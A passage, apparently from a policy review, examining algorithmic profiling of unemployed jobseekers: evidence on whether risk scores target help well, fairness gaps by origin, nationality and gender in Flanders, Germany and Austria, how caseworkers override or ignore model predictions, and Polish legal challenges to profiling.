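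The best experimental test of whether benefit rises with risk comes from the US state of Kentucky. A 1993 federal law required states to profile people who claimed unemployment insurance and to send those likely to use up their benefits to compulsory job-search services. Kentucky used a model to predict what share of their benefit entitlement each claimant would use, and gave them a score from 1 to 20 on that basis. Each local office took the highest scorers first. When an office had too few places left for everyone with the next score, a lottery decided who had to attend. Black, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, compared the 1,236 people who had to attend with the 745 who did not, across 286 such lotteries held between October 1994 and June 1996.

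Those who had to attend drew benefits for about 2.2 fewer weeks and earned about $1,050 more over the following year. The estimated reduction in weeks is probably too high, because the records didn't always count a second period on benefits. The money saved, $143 per person, would imply a reduction of less than one week. Even so, the scheme was cheap, at about $12 per person, or $22 including start-up costs.

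Most of the effect came before anyone received help. A letter told the selected claimants that they had to take part or might lose their benefits. About 13% of them left the benefit rolls after the first two weeks, compared with 4% of the others. The extra earnings came almost entirely in the first six months. The letter seems to have pushed some people who could already find work into doing so sooner. The people who had to take part were also more likely to leave benefits and then return, so some of them didn't stay in work.

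The model itself had some predictive power. The people it selected used 78% of their entitlement, against 67% for a random selection and 93% for a perfect one. But the effect of the scheme did not grow with the score:

| Score | Change in weeks on benefit | Change in earnings over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 13 | −2.2 | +$940 |
| 14 or 15 | −1.9 | −$1,257 |
| 16 | −3.1 | +$4,176 |
| 17 to 19 | −1.9 | +$690 |

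The four groups are small and the earnings figures very uncertain, so the results don't establish that a score of 16 is special. But if the score identified the people who gained most, the effects should have increased down the table, and they did not. In the working-paper version, which has the same title, Black, Smith and colleagues (2002) also estimated that the scheme did most for people who would otherwise have been on benefits for a middling time, and very little for those who would have used up their entitlement, the group the law was meant to reach.

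This was one scheme in a strong economy, and most of the services took only four to six hours. A year-long course might do more for people at high risk, since a letter is unlikely to push them into work if no employer will hire them. But the experiment shows that a service can't allocate just any programme by risk score and expect the people with the highest scores to gain most.

### Predicting the benefit directly

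A service could instead estimate how much each programme would change a person's prospects. This is harder than predicting unemployment, because no one can observe the same person both with and without the programme. Causal machine learning estimates such effects by comparing people who took part with similar people who did not, and looks for groups in which the difference is unusually large or small. A further step, policy learning, searches for the assignment rule with the best expected results.

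*From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (2024) applied these methods to records of everyone unemployed in Switzerland between 2004 and 2018. When the researchers kept each programme's share of participants the same, policy learning did no better than the actual assignments.

That could mean that Swiss caseworkers were already choosing well, that the characteristics in the records have little to do with who benefits, or that even these data were too limited to reveal a pattern. Unlike the Kentucky lotteries, the method also relies on the records including everything that affected both who joined a programme and who found work. If caseworkers sent their most motivated clients on courses and nobody recorded motivation, the courses would look better than they were. Even good predictions of who benefits would help only if caseworkers acted on them, and a separate Swiss experiment tested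 whether they would.

### Better predictions or more places?

Suppose, for now, that everyone at high risk should get help. A service with money to spend could improve its model or help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, worked out which would find more of the people who need it. They call the comparison the prediction-access ratio:

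ratio = gain from more capacity / gain from better prediction

Both gains are increases in the share of at-risk people whom the service reaches, which is the model's sensitivity. If the service would reach 12 more of every 100 at-risk people by adding caseworkers, and 6 more by improving the model, the ratio is 2. The service should then hire caseworkers unless they cost more than twice as much as improving the model.

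Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested this on German records of about 274,500 jobseekers. About 15% of the periods of unemployment lasted more than a year. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical for this kind of prediction. When the service could see only 10% of jobseekers, the model identified 28% of those at risk, and at 25% it identified 56%. To find three-quarters of them, the service would have to see roughly 40% of jobseekers.

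With a model of this quality, adding capacity generally helped more than improving prediction by the same amount. The mathematical analysis gave the same result for most realistic cases, as long as the service could take no more people than were at risk. Better prediction helped most when the existing model was close to useless or close to perfect. However, the comparison treats ten percentage points of extra capacity as equal to ten points more of explained variation, and that much improvement in prediction may be impossible. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which also studied German profiling, points out that agencies already have large datasets, so they would usually need richer information about each person to predict better.

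Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a much simpler model, a decision tree with four levels of questions that fits on one sheet of paper. It found only 1% to 8% fewer at-risk people. A service could reasonably accept that loss in exchange for a rule that caseworkers and jobseekers can read, and make up for the loss by seeing a few more people.

All this assumes that a false positive does no harm. That is reasonable if a flag leads to an early phone call, as in Flanders, but not if it leads to compulsory appointments or excludes the person from a course. These totals also don't show which groups the model misses. A German study of fairness in profiling examined that question using similar records.

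### What a mistake costs the jobseeker

The same mistake can help or harm someone, depending on what the service does with people it considers high-risk. Australia gives them more support. Kentucky also gave them more support, but with obligations attached. Poland gave less support to people in its third profile, and Austria planned to spend less on courses for people in its group C.

| | High risk brings more help | High risk brings less help |
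|---|---|---|
| Flagged, but would soon find work | Spends time on help they did not need, and may risk a sanction | Loses the chance of a course that could have led to a better job |
| Not flagged, but stays unemployed | Waits longer for help | Keeps access to the regular programmes |
| Flagged, and stays unemployed | Gets help early | Loses access to programmes that might have worked |

Where high risk brings more help, the worst mistake is usually to miss someone who needs it. In the example of 1,000 jobseekers, 80 people would wait for support while 160 others got support they could have managed without. A lower threshold would leave fewer people waiting but give more people help they don't need. That is worthwhile if the help is voluntary and there are enough places, but less so if people must attend or lose their benefits. Gallagher and Griffin warn that needless conditions can threaten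 a person's income and mental health. Someone with a job interview on the day of a compulsory workshop would also have to choose between them.

Where high risk brings less help, a false negative lets someone keep access to courses that a correct prediction would have taken away. The service should therefore set a high threshold and flag few people. But making the model more accurate would not solve the main problem. In the example, 280 people would lose access to the regular programmes, including 120 whom the model correctly predicted would not find work soon. A perfect model would spare the other 160, who were soon going to find work anyway, but exclude all 200 who were not. That would be defensible only if the programmes could not help those 200 people, which their risk scores can't show.

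## Which groups of jobseekers bear the errors?

A profiling model can be equally accurate for two groups of jobseekers but wrongly flag people in one group and miss people it should have flagged in the other. Which group is worse off depends on what the service does with a flag. Researchers have tested models for differences by origin, nationality and gender, and their findings are mixed.

### Foreign origin in Flanders

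Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, asked whether the Flemish model discriminates against jobseekers of foreign origin more than a simple rule would. They had the model's scores for all 288,765 people who registered with the service in 2016, and they knew who had gone on to find at least 28 days' work within six months. They compared three ways of flagging the same share of people, 33.8%, as high-risk. One was a lottery, one was a rule that flagged everybody with low skills, and the last was the model, which flagged everybody with less than a 45% chance of finding work. Struyven (2020), in *The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence*, gives the results:

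| | Lottery | Low-skills rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all jobseekers | 50.2% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy, Belgian origin | 51.5% | 59.4% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy, foreign origin | 45.8% | 51.5% | 66.0% |
| Flagged among those who found work, Belgian origin | 34.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| Flagged among those who found work, foreign origin | 34.1% | 42.9% | 38.9% |
| Ratio of the last two rates | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.63 |

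The model was about equally accurate for jobseekers of Belgian and foreign origin. But among people who found work, those of foreign origin were 2.6 times as likely to have been wrongly flagged. The low-skills rule was less unequal, although it wrongly flagged more people in both groups. Jobseekers who were about to find work were therefore better off under the model than under the rule, but only slightly if they were of foreign origin and much more if they were of Belgian origin.

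The ratio also depends on the threshold. With a very low threshold, the model flags few people, mostly of foreign origin. As the threshold rises, it flags more people of every origin and the two rates move closer together, until it flags everybody and both are 100%. The model is most accurate at the 45% threshold, so raising the threshold further makes the rates more equal but the model somewhat less accurate. Struyven points out that with a higher threshold the model could have matched the accuracy of the low-skills rule and discriminated less.

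In Flanders, a flag leads to an early phone call. The published rates imply that the model flagged about 69% of the foreign-origin jobseekers who did not find work, but about 42% of those of Belgian origin. People of Belgian origin were therefore more likely to miss a call they needed, while people of foreign origin got more calls they didn't need. If a flag led to closer checks on someone's job search, people of foreign origin would clearly be worse off. Some of the Flemish service's other tools come closer to such checks. Zwaenepoel and Zanoni (2025) studied one of them, a dashboard that displays jobseekers' efforts to find work.

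### Why an accurate score makes unequal mistakes

The same published rates imply that about 70% of flagged jobseekers of Belgian origin failed to find work within six months, as did about 75% of those of foreign origin, so a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. By that standard the model was fair, or even slightly lenient towards people of foreign origin, although it was badly unfair when judged by false positives. The two standards give different results because the groups had different chances of finding work to begin with.

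An invented example shows why. Suppose a score gives each jobseeker either a 10% or a 50% risk of long-term unemployment, and is accurate for both townspeople and villagers. Each group has 1,000 jobseekers. The service flags everyone with a 50% risk, which includes 250 townspeople and 500 villagers.

| | Town | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and stay unemployed | 125 | 250 |
| Flagged, but find work | 125 | 250 |
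| Not flagged, but stay unemployed | 75 | 50 |
| Not flagged, and find work | 675 | 450 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 125 of 200, or 62.5% | 250 of 300, or 83.3% |
| Flagged among those who find work | 125 of 800, or 15.6% | 250 of 700, or 35.7% |

Nobody has treated the villagers unfairly in calculating the score. But villagers who will find work are more than twice as likely to have a flag as townspeople who will. The three measures in the last rows are tied together by a formula, in which p is the share of a group that becomes long-term unemployed:

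false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

The formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.25 × 1 × 0.625 = 0.156 for the town, where p is 0.2, and 0.43 × 1 × 0.833 = 0.357 for the village, where p is 0.3. If two groups differ in p but have the same precision, their false-positive rates and sensitivities can't both be equal unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives. More data or a better model would not remove this conflict unless the predictions were perfect.

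The service could still equalise one measure. For example, it could lower the villagers' false-positive rate to 15.6% by drawing lots and flagging only 219 of the 500 at the higher level. It would then flag about 109 of the 300 villagers who will stay unemployed, instead of 250. If a flag brings help, this takes help away from about 140 villagers who need it, and villagers already have the worse prospects. If a flag shuts people out of courses, as Poland's third profile did, it lets 281 villagers keep their access. A service should therefore decide what a flag will do before it chooses a fairness measure, because equal sensitivity matters most when the flag is a benefit and equal false-positive rates matter most when it is a burden.

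### Who gets the help in Germany

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021), Kern, Bach and colleagues kept jobseekers' scores the same and tested the effect of changing which scores qualify for support. The models were experimental because German caseworkers still do most of the profiling themselves. The data came from a 2% sample of labour market records and covered 643,690 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2016. About 15% of these periods lasted more than a year.

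Kern and colleagues fitted four models to the records up to 2015 and tested them on 2016. Two were logistic regressions, one with a penalty to stop it relying on uninformative variables. The others were a random forest and gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. Gradient boosting did best, though the random forest and the penalised regression were close behind. When gradient boosting flagged the riskiest 10% of jobseekers, it was 84.7% accurate, with 37% precision and 29% sensitivity. Flagging nobody would have been about 87% accurate. Flagging the riskiest 25% raised sensitivity to 58% but lowered precision to 30%.

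They then compared the make-up of the flagged groups under three rules. Two gave priority to the highest risks, while the other took the middle half of the scores, much as Austria planned to concentrate its spending on its middle group. These are the differences for gradient boosting, in percentage points:

| | Women compared with men | Non-Germans compared with Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Actually became long-term unemployed | +1 | −2 |
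| Flagged, riskiest 10% | +3 | −6 |
| Flagged, riskiest 25% | +7 | −12 |
| Flagged, middle 50% | −3 | +23 |

Under the first two rules, non-Germans would get help less often than Germans. Under the last rule, with the same model, they would get it far more often because so many of their scores were in the middle. The first two rules also exaggerated the real differences between the two groups, which were very small.

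None of the models used gender or nationality, but the differences still arose through related information, such as work history. Kern and colleagues describe the same problem in Flanders, where language skills indicate a good deal about origin. Leaving a characteristic out therefore does not guarantee equal treatment. Fitting the models to 2015 alone, which excluded older records that might have contained more discrimination, gave similar gaps.

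The German and Flemish results seem to differ on which group has the worse prospects, perhaps partly because nationality and origin are different things. The German records also count a period of unemployment as over when someone stops dealing with the employment service. If non-Germans do this more often, some of their apparent successes are only departures from the register, and the models would have learned from these departures to rate non-Germans as low-risk.

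These comparisons show who gets flagged, but not whether the flag is correct. In the later journal version, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024) also compared performance within subgroups and found that models with good average results could be considerably less accurate for vulnerable groups.

Averages can hide other gaps. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, which uses commercial software to shortlist jobseekers for employers. Across about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies, results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted at 79% of the men's rate. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The software shortlists jobseekers rather than profiling them, but a profiling audit could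 also miss absent groups if it checked only the people already in the system.

### The coefficient for women in Austria

The Austrian dispute began when people saw the negative coefficients for being a woman and, among women only, for care responsibilities. The head of AMS justified leaving out men's care responsibilities by saying they had shown minimal effect on men's job prospects. More generally, AMS argued that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. If employers are less likely to hire women, an accurate forecast has to include that.

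Allhutter and colleagues object to how the agency planned to use its statistics. They argue that a record of past discrimination is not a neutral basis for allocating support. Groups that employers have marginalised are more likely to be placed in group C, where they would get less help, so the service would add to their disadvantage.

Both sides could have paid more attention to which threshold was involved. The published equation concerned only the threshold between group A and group B, and group B had priority for spending. The shop assistant from the earlier example, in a district with a middling labour market, scores 64% and is in group B. A man with the same record would score 67% and be in group A, so in this case the gender coefficient improves her claim to a training place.

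At the bottom of the scale, a similar deduction would do the opposite and could push a woman from B into C. How often that would have happened depends on the long-term models, but AMS had released only two of its 96 models by late 2019, according to *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019). Johannes Kopf, an AMS board member, answered that women were underrepresented in group C and that AMS was committed to spending half its resources on women. That is a reasonable defence of the overall budget, but it doesn't justify placing a woman in group C if a man with the same record would be in B. Catherine Barnard, a discrimination lawyer at Cambridge, told Kayser-Bril that the method probably breached EU law, even if advisers could overrule it. AMS said that it complied with all the rules.

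A service could also use the same score to justify extra help. Under German law, employment support should improve women's chances and remove existing disadvantages. Kern and colleagues suggest that a service could accept a prediction biased against women and use it to give them more support. Removing gender from the model might then hurt women, because it would make their chances look better than they are.

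*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) was the first test of the Austrian model's fairness on real jobseekers. It applied the coefficients for young people to 678 jobseekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. In this version, being a woman raised the score by 0.20, while having care responsibilities lowered it by 1.05. The model was 67% accurate. Among the people who did not find work, it wrongly put 7% in group A, where they would have lost priority for support. That rate was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men, so nearly all of these mistakes must have concerned women. These women would have lost out because the model overestimated their chances of finding work, which was not what the public argument had been about.

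The test group had only about 200 people, so only about ten were wrongly placed in group A. Achterhold and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by adjusting the predictions separately for each sex. This cut the gap from 19 points to 4 and reduced accuracy only slightly, to 64%. But the overall share of people wrongly placed in group A rose from 7% to 11%, so the method narrowed the gap partly by wrongly placing more men in that group.

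### Do the errors reinforce themselves?

Critics also fear that a profiling model could make its own predictions come true. If a service gives women less training because the model rates their chances lower, some women who would have found work with training stay unemployed. When the service refits the model on data that include these outcomes, the model rates women's chances lower still. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-fulfilling feedback loop.

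The argument is sound, but it depends on the courses working, on the model affecting who gets them, and on the service refitting the model with the new records. If the service gives more help to people rated high risk, the loop can have the opposite effect. Good support improves their outcomes, the refitted model then rates them as lower risk, and the service may withdraw the support. Achterhold and colleagues note that the Austrian coefficients already reflect the help caseworkers had been giving.

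Nobody seems to have measured such a loop in a working employment service. Austria never used its model nationwide, and Poland's points did not come from past outcomes, so new outcomes could not change them. The nearest evidence is a simulation inspired by the Austrian plan. *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2022) simulates a population with two groups, one of them less skilled on average. Employers can see two skills, but the employment service only one. In each round some people find jobs, while the service sorts the rest with a regularly updated model and gives them help that raises their skills.

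When the model used group membership, the skills gap among jobseekers shrank in every scenario, though it never closed. It shrank least when only people with good prospects got help. In most scenarios, the gap hardly changed if the model ignored group membership. This supports the case for using gender to direct extra help, but using group membership also led the model to rate some people as poor prospects only because of their group. The simulation assumed that employers don't hold a long spell of unemployment against an applicant. In reality they may, which is one way withholding help could do lasting damage.

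A loop could also be hard to notice from the usual statistics. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, studied lending mathematically and found that a fairer policy can also be better for the lender once lending decisions have changed borrowers' circumstances. They also found that a decision-maker's accuracy can improve because people's prospects have declined. Similarly, if an employment service denied courses to people with low scores and more of them stayed unemployed, its predictions would look more accurate.

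Equal predictions do not guarantee equal outcomes either. According to Achterhold and colleagues' summary, Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, found in Swiss data that meeting common fairness criteria is not enough to close the gender gap in unemployment. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. That seems too strong for a system like Poland's, where a few points could take away someone's right to a course, but it is a good reason to track what happens to jobseekers. A service could compare people just above and just below a threshold, who are otherwise much alike, and see whether those who got less help were still worse off two or three years later.

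## Do caseworkers correct the algorithm?

A caseworker overrides a model by replacing the group or recommendation it produced. Caseworkers can have the authority to do this and hardly ever use it. Yet employment services often answer worries about a model's errors by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision. An Austrian court accepted in 2025 that advisers had full authority to depart from the score.

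Caseworkers may accept wrong outputs or ignore useful ones. They may accept wrong outputs perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces without enough independent checking. Reducing one error can increase the other, since caseworkers who learn to distrust bad predictions may also dismiss good ones. The best evidence on accepting wrong outputs comes from Poland, and the best on ignoring useful ones comes from Switzerland.

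### Accepting the profile in Poland

Polish counsellors could change the profile that the computer calculated. They did so in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures from 2015 cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018). Almost half of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. This is compatible with the low overall rate because counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014, and one who profiled them all would have changed one or two profiles at that rate.

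If counsellors had corrected every mistake, their few changes would mean that the form was right more than 99% of the time. No profiling model with published test results comes close to that, and the Polish form had the basic faults that Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues described. Counsellors must therefore have left many wrong profiles in place.

Counsellors in Poland rarely overrode the algorithm. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why, and found that counsellors were reluctant to intervene even though they were critical of the algorithm. Automation bias, or too much trust in the computer, is therefore a poor explanation for much of what happened.

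Counsellors had to type a justification to change the profile the computer assigned, but not to accept it. The software also warned them that it recorded every change, so the ministry could check the changes later.

Counsellors also had very little time. The average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014. In 2015, 69% took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. Many interviews took place in open or shared offices, where a jobseeker might not want to mention an illness or a prison sentence. Counsellors could hardly learn enough about someone under these conditions to say that the profile was wrong.

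Counsellors also had little to gain from moving someone out of the third profile, which gave the least support. They saw these jobseekers less often, sometimes only twice a year, and one counsellor saw it as an advantage that "I don't have to take care of them". Offices with better employment results received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. One manager told staff to choose motivated people from the first profile for training because this would improve the office's results. A counsellor who corrected the profile of someone with poor prospects could therefore make the office's results worse.

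*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on caseworkers' oversight into four kinds: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. In Poland, the policy influences included a law that contained no criteria for the profiles, so counsellors had no rule to cite against the computer. The caseloads and bonuses were organisational influences. Professionalism plausibly includes whether counsellors thought the decision was theirs to make, and the green warning was part of the technology. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental habits that lead people to rely too much on machines. Training staff to be more sceptical might help with those habits, but it would not have given Polish counsellors longer interviews or a reason to risk the ministry's attention.

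### Changing the answers instead

Counsellors could also influence a profile before the computer calculated it. The ministry advised them not to show jobseekers the questionnaire or its answer choices, so jobseekers replied in their own words and the counsellor decided which box to tick. Someone might say that they would commute for three hours a day if the pay was good enough. The form had no option for a conditional answer, so the counsellor had to decide whether this counted as being ready to commute.

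The form also offered 22 reasons why someone might find it difficult to take a job, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought their only problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to keep asking questions until the person mentioned a problem on the list, such as poor health. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the points would have been.

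Ticking a different box does not count as an override, so the official figure of 0.58% understates how much counsellors affected the results. But counsellors were not always correcting the algorithm. Putting a homeless person in the third profile took away their right to the regular programmes. The ministry's handbook also allowed counsellors to change a profile when a jobseeker's attitude did not seem to match their answers, which encouraged overrides based on suspicion. Jobseekers could not see which boxes the counsellor had ticked, and had no right of appeal. Unlike an official override, an adjusted answer came with no written reason and looked like any other answer.

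### Ignoring the predictions in Switzerland

The Swiss government wanted to know whether caseworkers would choose better programmes if they saw computer predictions of what was likely to work. In a pilot from mid-2005 to December 2005, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, randomly assigned 146 caseworkers to receive predictions and 137 colleagues in the same offices to work without them. They had excluded caseworkers who said they did not want to take part, so the participants were probably more open to the idea than most caseworkers.

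The system used the records of about 460,000 earlier jobseekers. For each client, it predicted the number of months of stable work in the next year under each type of programme, including no programme for now. In one example, it predicted 6.7 months without a programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search or personality course. A website showed the statistically best options in green and the worst in red, and updated them every two weeks. Caseworkers had a one-hour introduction and could use or ignore the predictions.

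Mostly they ignored them. They looked at the predictions for only 37% of their clients, and 21 caseworkers never looked at any. Their choices were also no closer to the system's advice than those of colleagues who could not see it:

| | With predictions | Without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Choice matched the top-rated option | 12% | 12% |
| Choice matched any of the options rated best | 29% | 29% |

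These figures leave out Geneva, where caseworkers hardly opened the system. Behncke and colleagues also estimated the effect on clients whose predictions a caseworker had looked at. They again found no clear change in the choice of programme, and they found no clear effect on employment.

The control group's choices were very different from the system's, so the caseworkers had not simply reached its conclusions on their own. Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers were too confident in their own experience, or feared that a national version would take decisions away from them. Similar fears helped stop a Canadian system before any office had tried it.

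Caseworkers may also have had aims other than the one the system measured. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the clients' personal situation, while 25% chose a rapid return to work. The law puts most weight on a rapid return, and the system counted only months of work in the coming year. A caseworker who ignored the prediction and sent an anxious client on a course to restore her confidence was therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

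It is also unclear how much jobseekers lost. *What is the value added by caseworkers?* (Lechner and Smith, 2007) found that Swiss caseworkers choosing programmes in 1998 did about as well as random allocation, while statistical rules did substantially better. But the later Swiss study of policy learning found no such improvement. The 2005 experiment can't settle the disagreement because so few caseworkers changed their choices.

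Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers a bonus for following the predictions during a pilot, which would make it possible to test whether the predictions help jobseekers. A permanent bonus would be a bad idea, because it would also reward caseworkers for following wrong predictions.

### An unexpected response in Fribourg

Caseworkers can also respond to a prediction in a way that the service did not intend. The Swiss canton of Fribourg used a model to predict how many days each new jobseeker would take to find work, so that caseworkers could give more support to people at risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers first recorded their own prediction, then saw the model's for a randomly chosen half of their clients. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analysed the results for 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October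 2013 and February 2014.

Caseworkers who saw the model's predictions put extra effort into the wrong people, those already expected to find work soon. When the model predicted that someone would find work within 90 days, seeing the prediction made caseworkers about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. They did not meet more often with people who were predicted to take longer. People with short predictions also left unemployment faster when their caseworkers saw the prediction, and about 7 percentage points more of them were in work after three months. The evidence for an effect after a year is weaker.

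Arni and Körtner think that caseworkers were protecting their reputations. If a client is still unemployed after 150 days, a supervisor may blame the caseworker when the model predicted 60 days, but nobody will be surprised when it predicted 300. Without the model's predictions, caseworkers did not give more meetings to the people they themselves expected to find work quickly, which counts against the alternative explanation that they always prefer easy cases. The reputation theory fits these results, though it assumes that supervisors saw the predictions and judged caseworkers by them. A more direct test would be to hide the predictions from some supervisors and see whether their caseworkers' behaviour changed.

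The model also predicted poorly, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own predictions. Caseworkers would have been right to give it little weight, but it still changed whom they met. An override rate would not have shown this effect, because the model gave only a forecast and no instruction that a caseworker could reject.

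### Do explanations help?

A caseworker who sees only "high risk" has little to check. An explanation might help, for example by showing that the score depends on a long employment gap that the caseworker knows was parental leave. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, tested explanations with 156 counsellors in an EU country, apparently Portugal. According to *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), the Portuguese employment service uses the same kind of tool, which rates jobseekers as low, medium or high risk and leaves the choice of support to counsellors.

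The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. All the counsellors saw the model's risk score and could keep its assessment or replace it with their own. In three centres, they also saw the six characteristics that contributed most to the result, which for someone at high risk were the six that raised the score most. The researchers later checked who had become long-term unemployed.

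Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation contradicted what they already believed about a characteristic. Suppose a counsellor thinks that people with degrees find work easily, and the explanation lists a jobseeker's degree as a reason for her high risk. The counsellor may concentrate on the degree and pay too little attention to the jobseeker's age or her two years out of work. Wan and colleagues argue that explanations draw attention to such disagreements and away from other relevant facts. The result is plausible, but only six centres took part, so differences between them could account for some of it.

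The experiment with explanations suggests only that a service should test whether caseworkers decide better when they can see how a score came about, instead of assuming it. It isn't a reason to keep the model obscure. Sweden's employment service chose a machine-learning model even though a much more transparent statistical model was almost as accurate, according to work by Berman (2023) discussed in *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang, 2024). The simpler model would have let caseworkers and auditors see how each score came about.

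Caseworkers within one service use the same tool very differently. Sirman-Winkler and colleagues describe a French study in which some advisers ignored the profiling tool and entered the data afterwards, some used it to check their own judgement, and others left most of the assessment to it. Older advisers with civil-service status were more reluctant to use it than younger ones. An average for the whole service would not show which advisers never questioned the tool.

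### What an override rate can't show

Few services seem to publish override rates, and the Polish figure is more than ten years old. Newer figures would be useful but hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that the model is accurate or that staff are passive, while a high rate could mean that staff are correcting a bad model or making a good one less accurate.

In the earlier example of 1,000 jobseekers, the model was right about 760 and wrong about 240. Suppose two offices each override 50 of its predictions. In one, caseworkers choose carefully, and 40 of their 50 changes are right. In the other, they choose no better than at random. Since 24% of the model's predictions are wrong, they correct about 12 errors and introduce about 38.

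| | Careful office | Random office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors corrected | 40 | 12 |
| New errors | 10 | 38 |
| Errors remaining | 210 | 266 |
| Accuracy after overrides | 79.0% | 73.4% |

An office that never overrode anything would stay at 76%, ahead of the random office. If q is the share of overrides that are right, then:

change in accuracy = override rate × (2q − 1)

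Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. A service should also count overrides that give people more support separately from those that take it away, because caseworkers could improve overall accuracy by correctly removing people from a programme while overlooking others who needed it.

There is evidence that caseworkers have information that a model lacks. *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that counsellors in Flanders appear to have valuable private information about jobseekers' prospects. In the German comparison of predictions, adding caseworkers' forecasts to the model also improved its predictions. Caseworkers could therefore make good overrides, but a service has to find out whether its own caseworkers do.

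Checking overrides against later outcomes is hard because an override can change the outcome. Suppose a caseworker moves a man from low to high risk, he gets a training place as a result, and he finds a job. In the statistics the override looks like a mistake, although it may be the reason he is working. Researchers can partly solve this by having caseworkers record their own prediction before they see the model's, as in Fribourg, and comparing both with what happens to people who received the same support. A randomised trial in which only some offices can override the model would be better, but it would be acceptable only if a wrong score does little harm.

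A service could also test caseworkers by planting errors. It might give them 100 old case files, 20 of them with the wrong score, and count how many of the 20 they catch. It would also have to count how many of the 80 correct scores they change, since someone who rejected every score would catch all the planted errors. If caseworkers caught 15 errors and changed only 4 correct scores, their checking would have some value. With only 2 caught, the service could not rely on them as a safeguard, whatever its override rate.

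Testing caseworkers on old files is safe because no jobseeker loses anything if a caseworker misses an error. But caseworkers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they do when the waiting room is full. A more realistic test would put a few wrong scores into everyday work and have a supervisor correct any that caseworkers miss before they affect a jobseeker's support.

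## How have jobseekers, regulators and courts challenged profiling?

Jobseekers can try to challenge a wrong profile that a caseworker leaves in place, but few people in Poland or Austria were able to. The challenges that mattered came from an activist group, an ombudsman and a data protection authority. Profiling ended in both countries after legal arguments that were mainly about personal data and who makes the decision, and hardly addressed whether the profiles were right.

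### Secrecy in Poland

Polish jobseekers did not see which answers the counsellor had ticked. They also did not know which facts about them the computer used, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). HIIG, a Berlin research institute, pointed out that the rules also made it hard to change someone's category. Some people made formal complaints, and others tried to game the system. But it was difficult to make a good complaint. A woman in the third profile might know that she couldn't get a training course, but not whether the reason was her age, her answer about health insurance or a box the counsellor had ticked by mistake.

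The ministry defended the secrecy by arguing that unemployed people would cheat if they knew the formula. Some probably would have, since honest answers could keep them off a course. But the secrecy also prevented anyone outside the ministry from checking the formula. In 2016 a court confirmed that the formula was public information because it affected who received public services (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*). The ministry had to release its questionnaire and handbook to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation.

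Panoptykon also persuaded Poland's ombudsman, the Commissioner for Human Rights, to challenge profiling before the Constitutional Tribunal, which decides whether Polish laws comply with the constitution. The ombudsman's main complaint, in *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, was that the law allowed the use of personal data without proper guarantees. The ombudsman also argued that jobseekers had no adequate way to appeal against a profile.

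### The Tribunal's narrow ruling

The Constitutional Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018) sets out the judges' unanimous ruling of 6 June 2018, in which the ombudsman won only part of the case. The judges found that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile, so the ombudsman lost on the point that probably mattered most to people in the third profile. The word "separate" may mean that the judges expected jobseekers to challenge their profile when disputing some other decision, but that would be a slow way to get onto a course.

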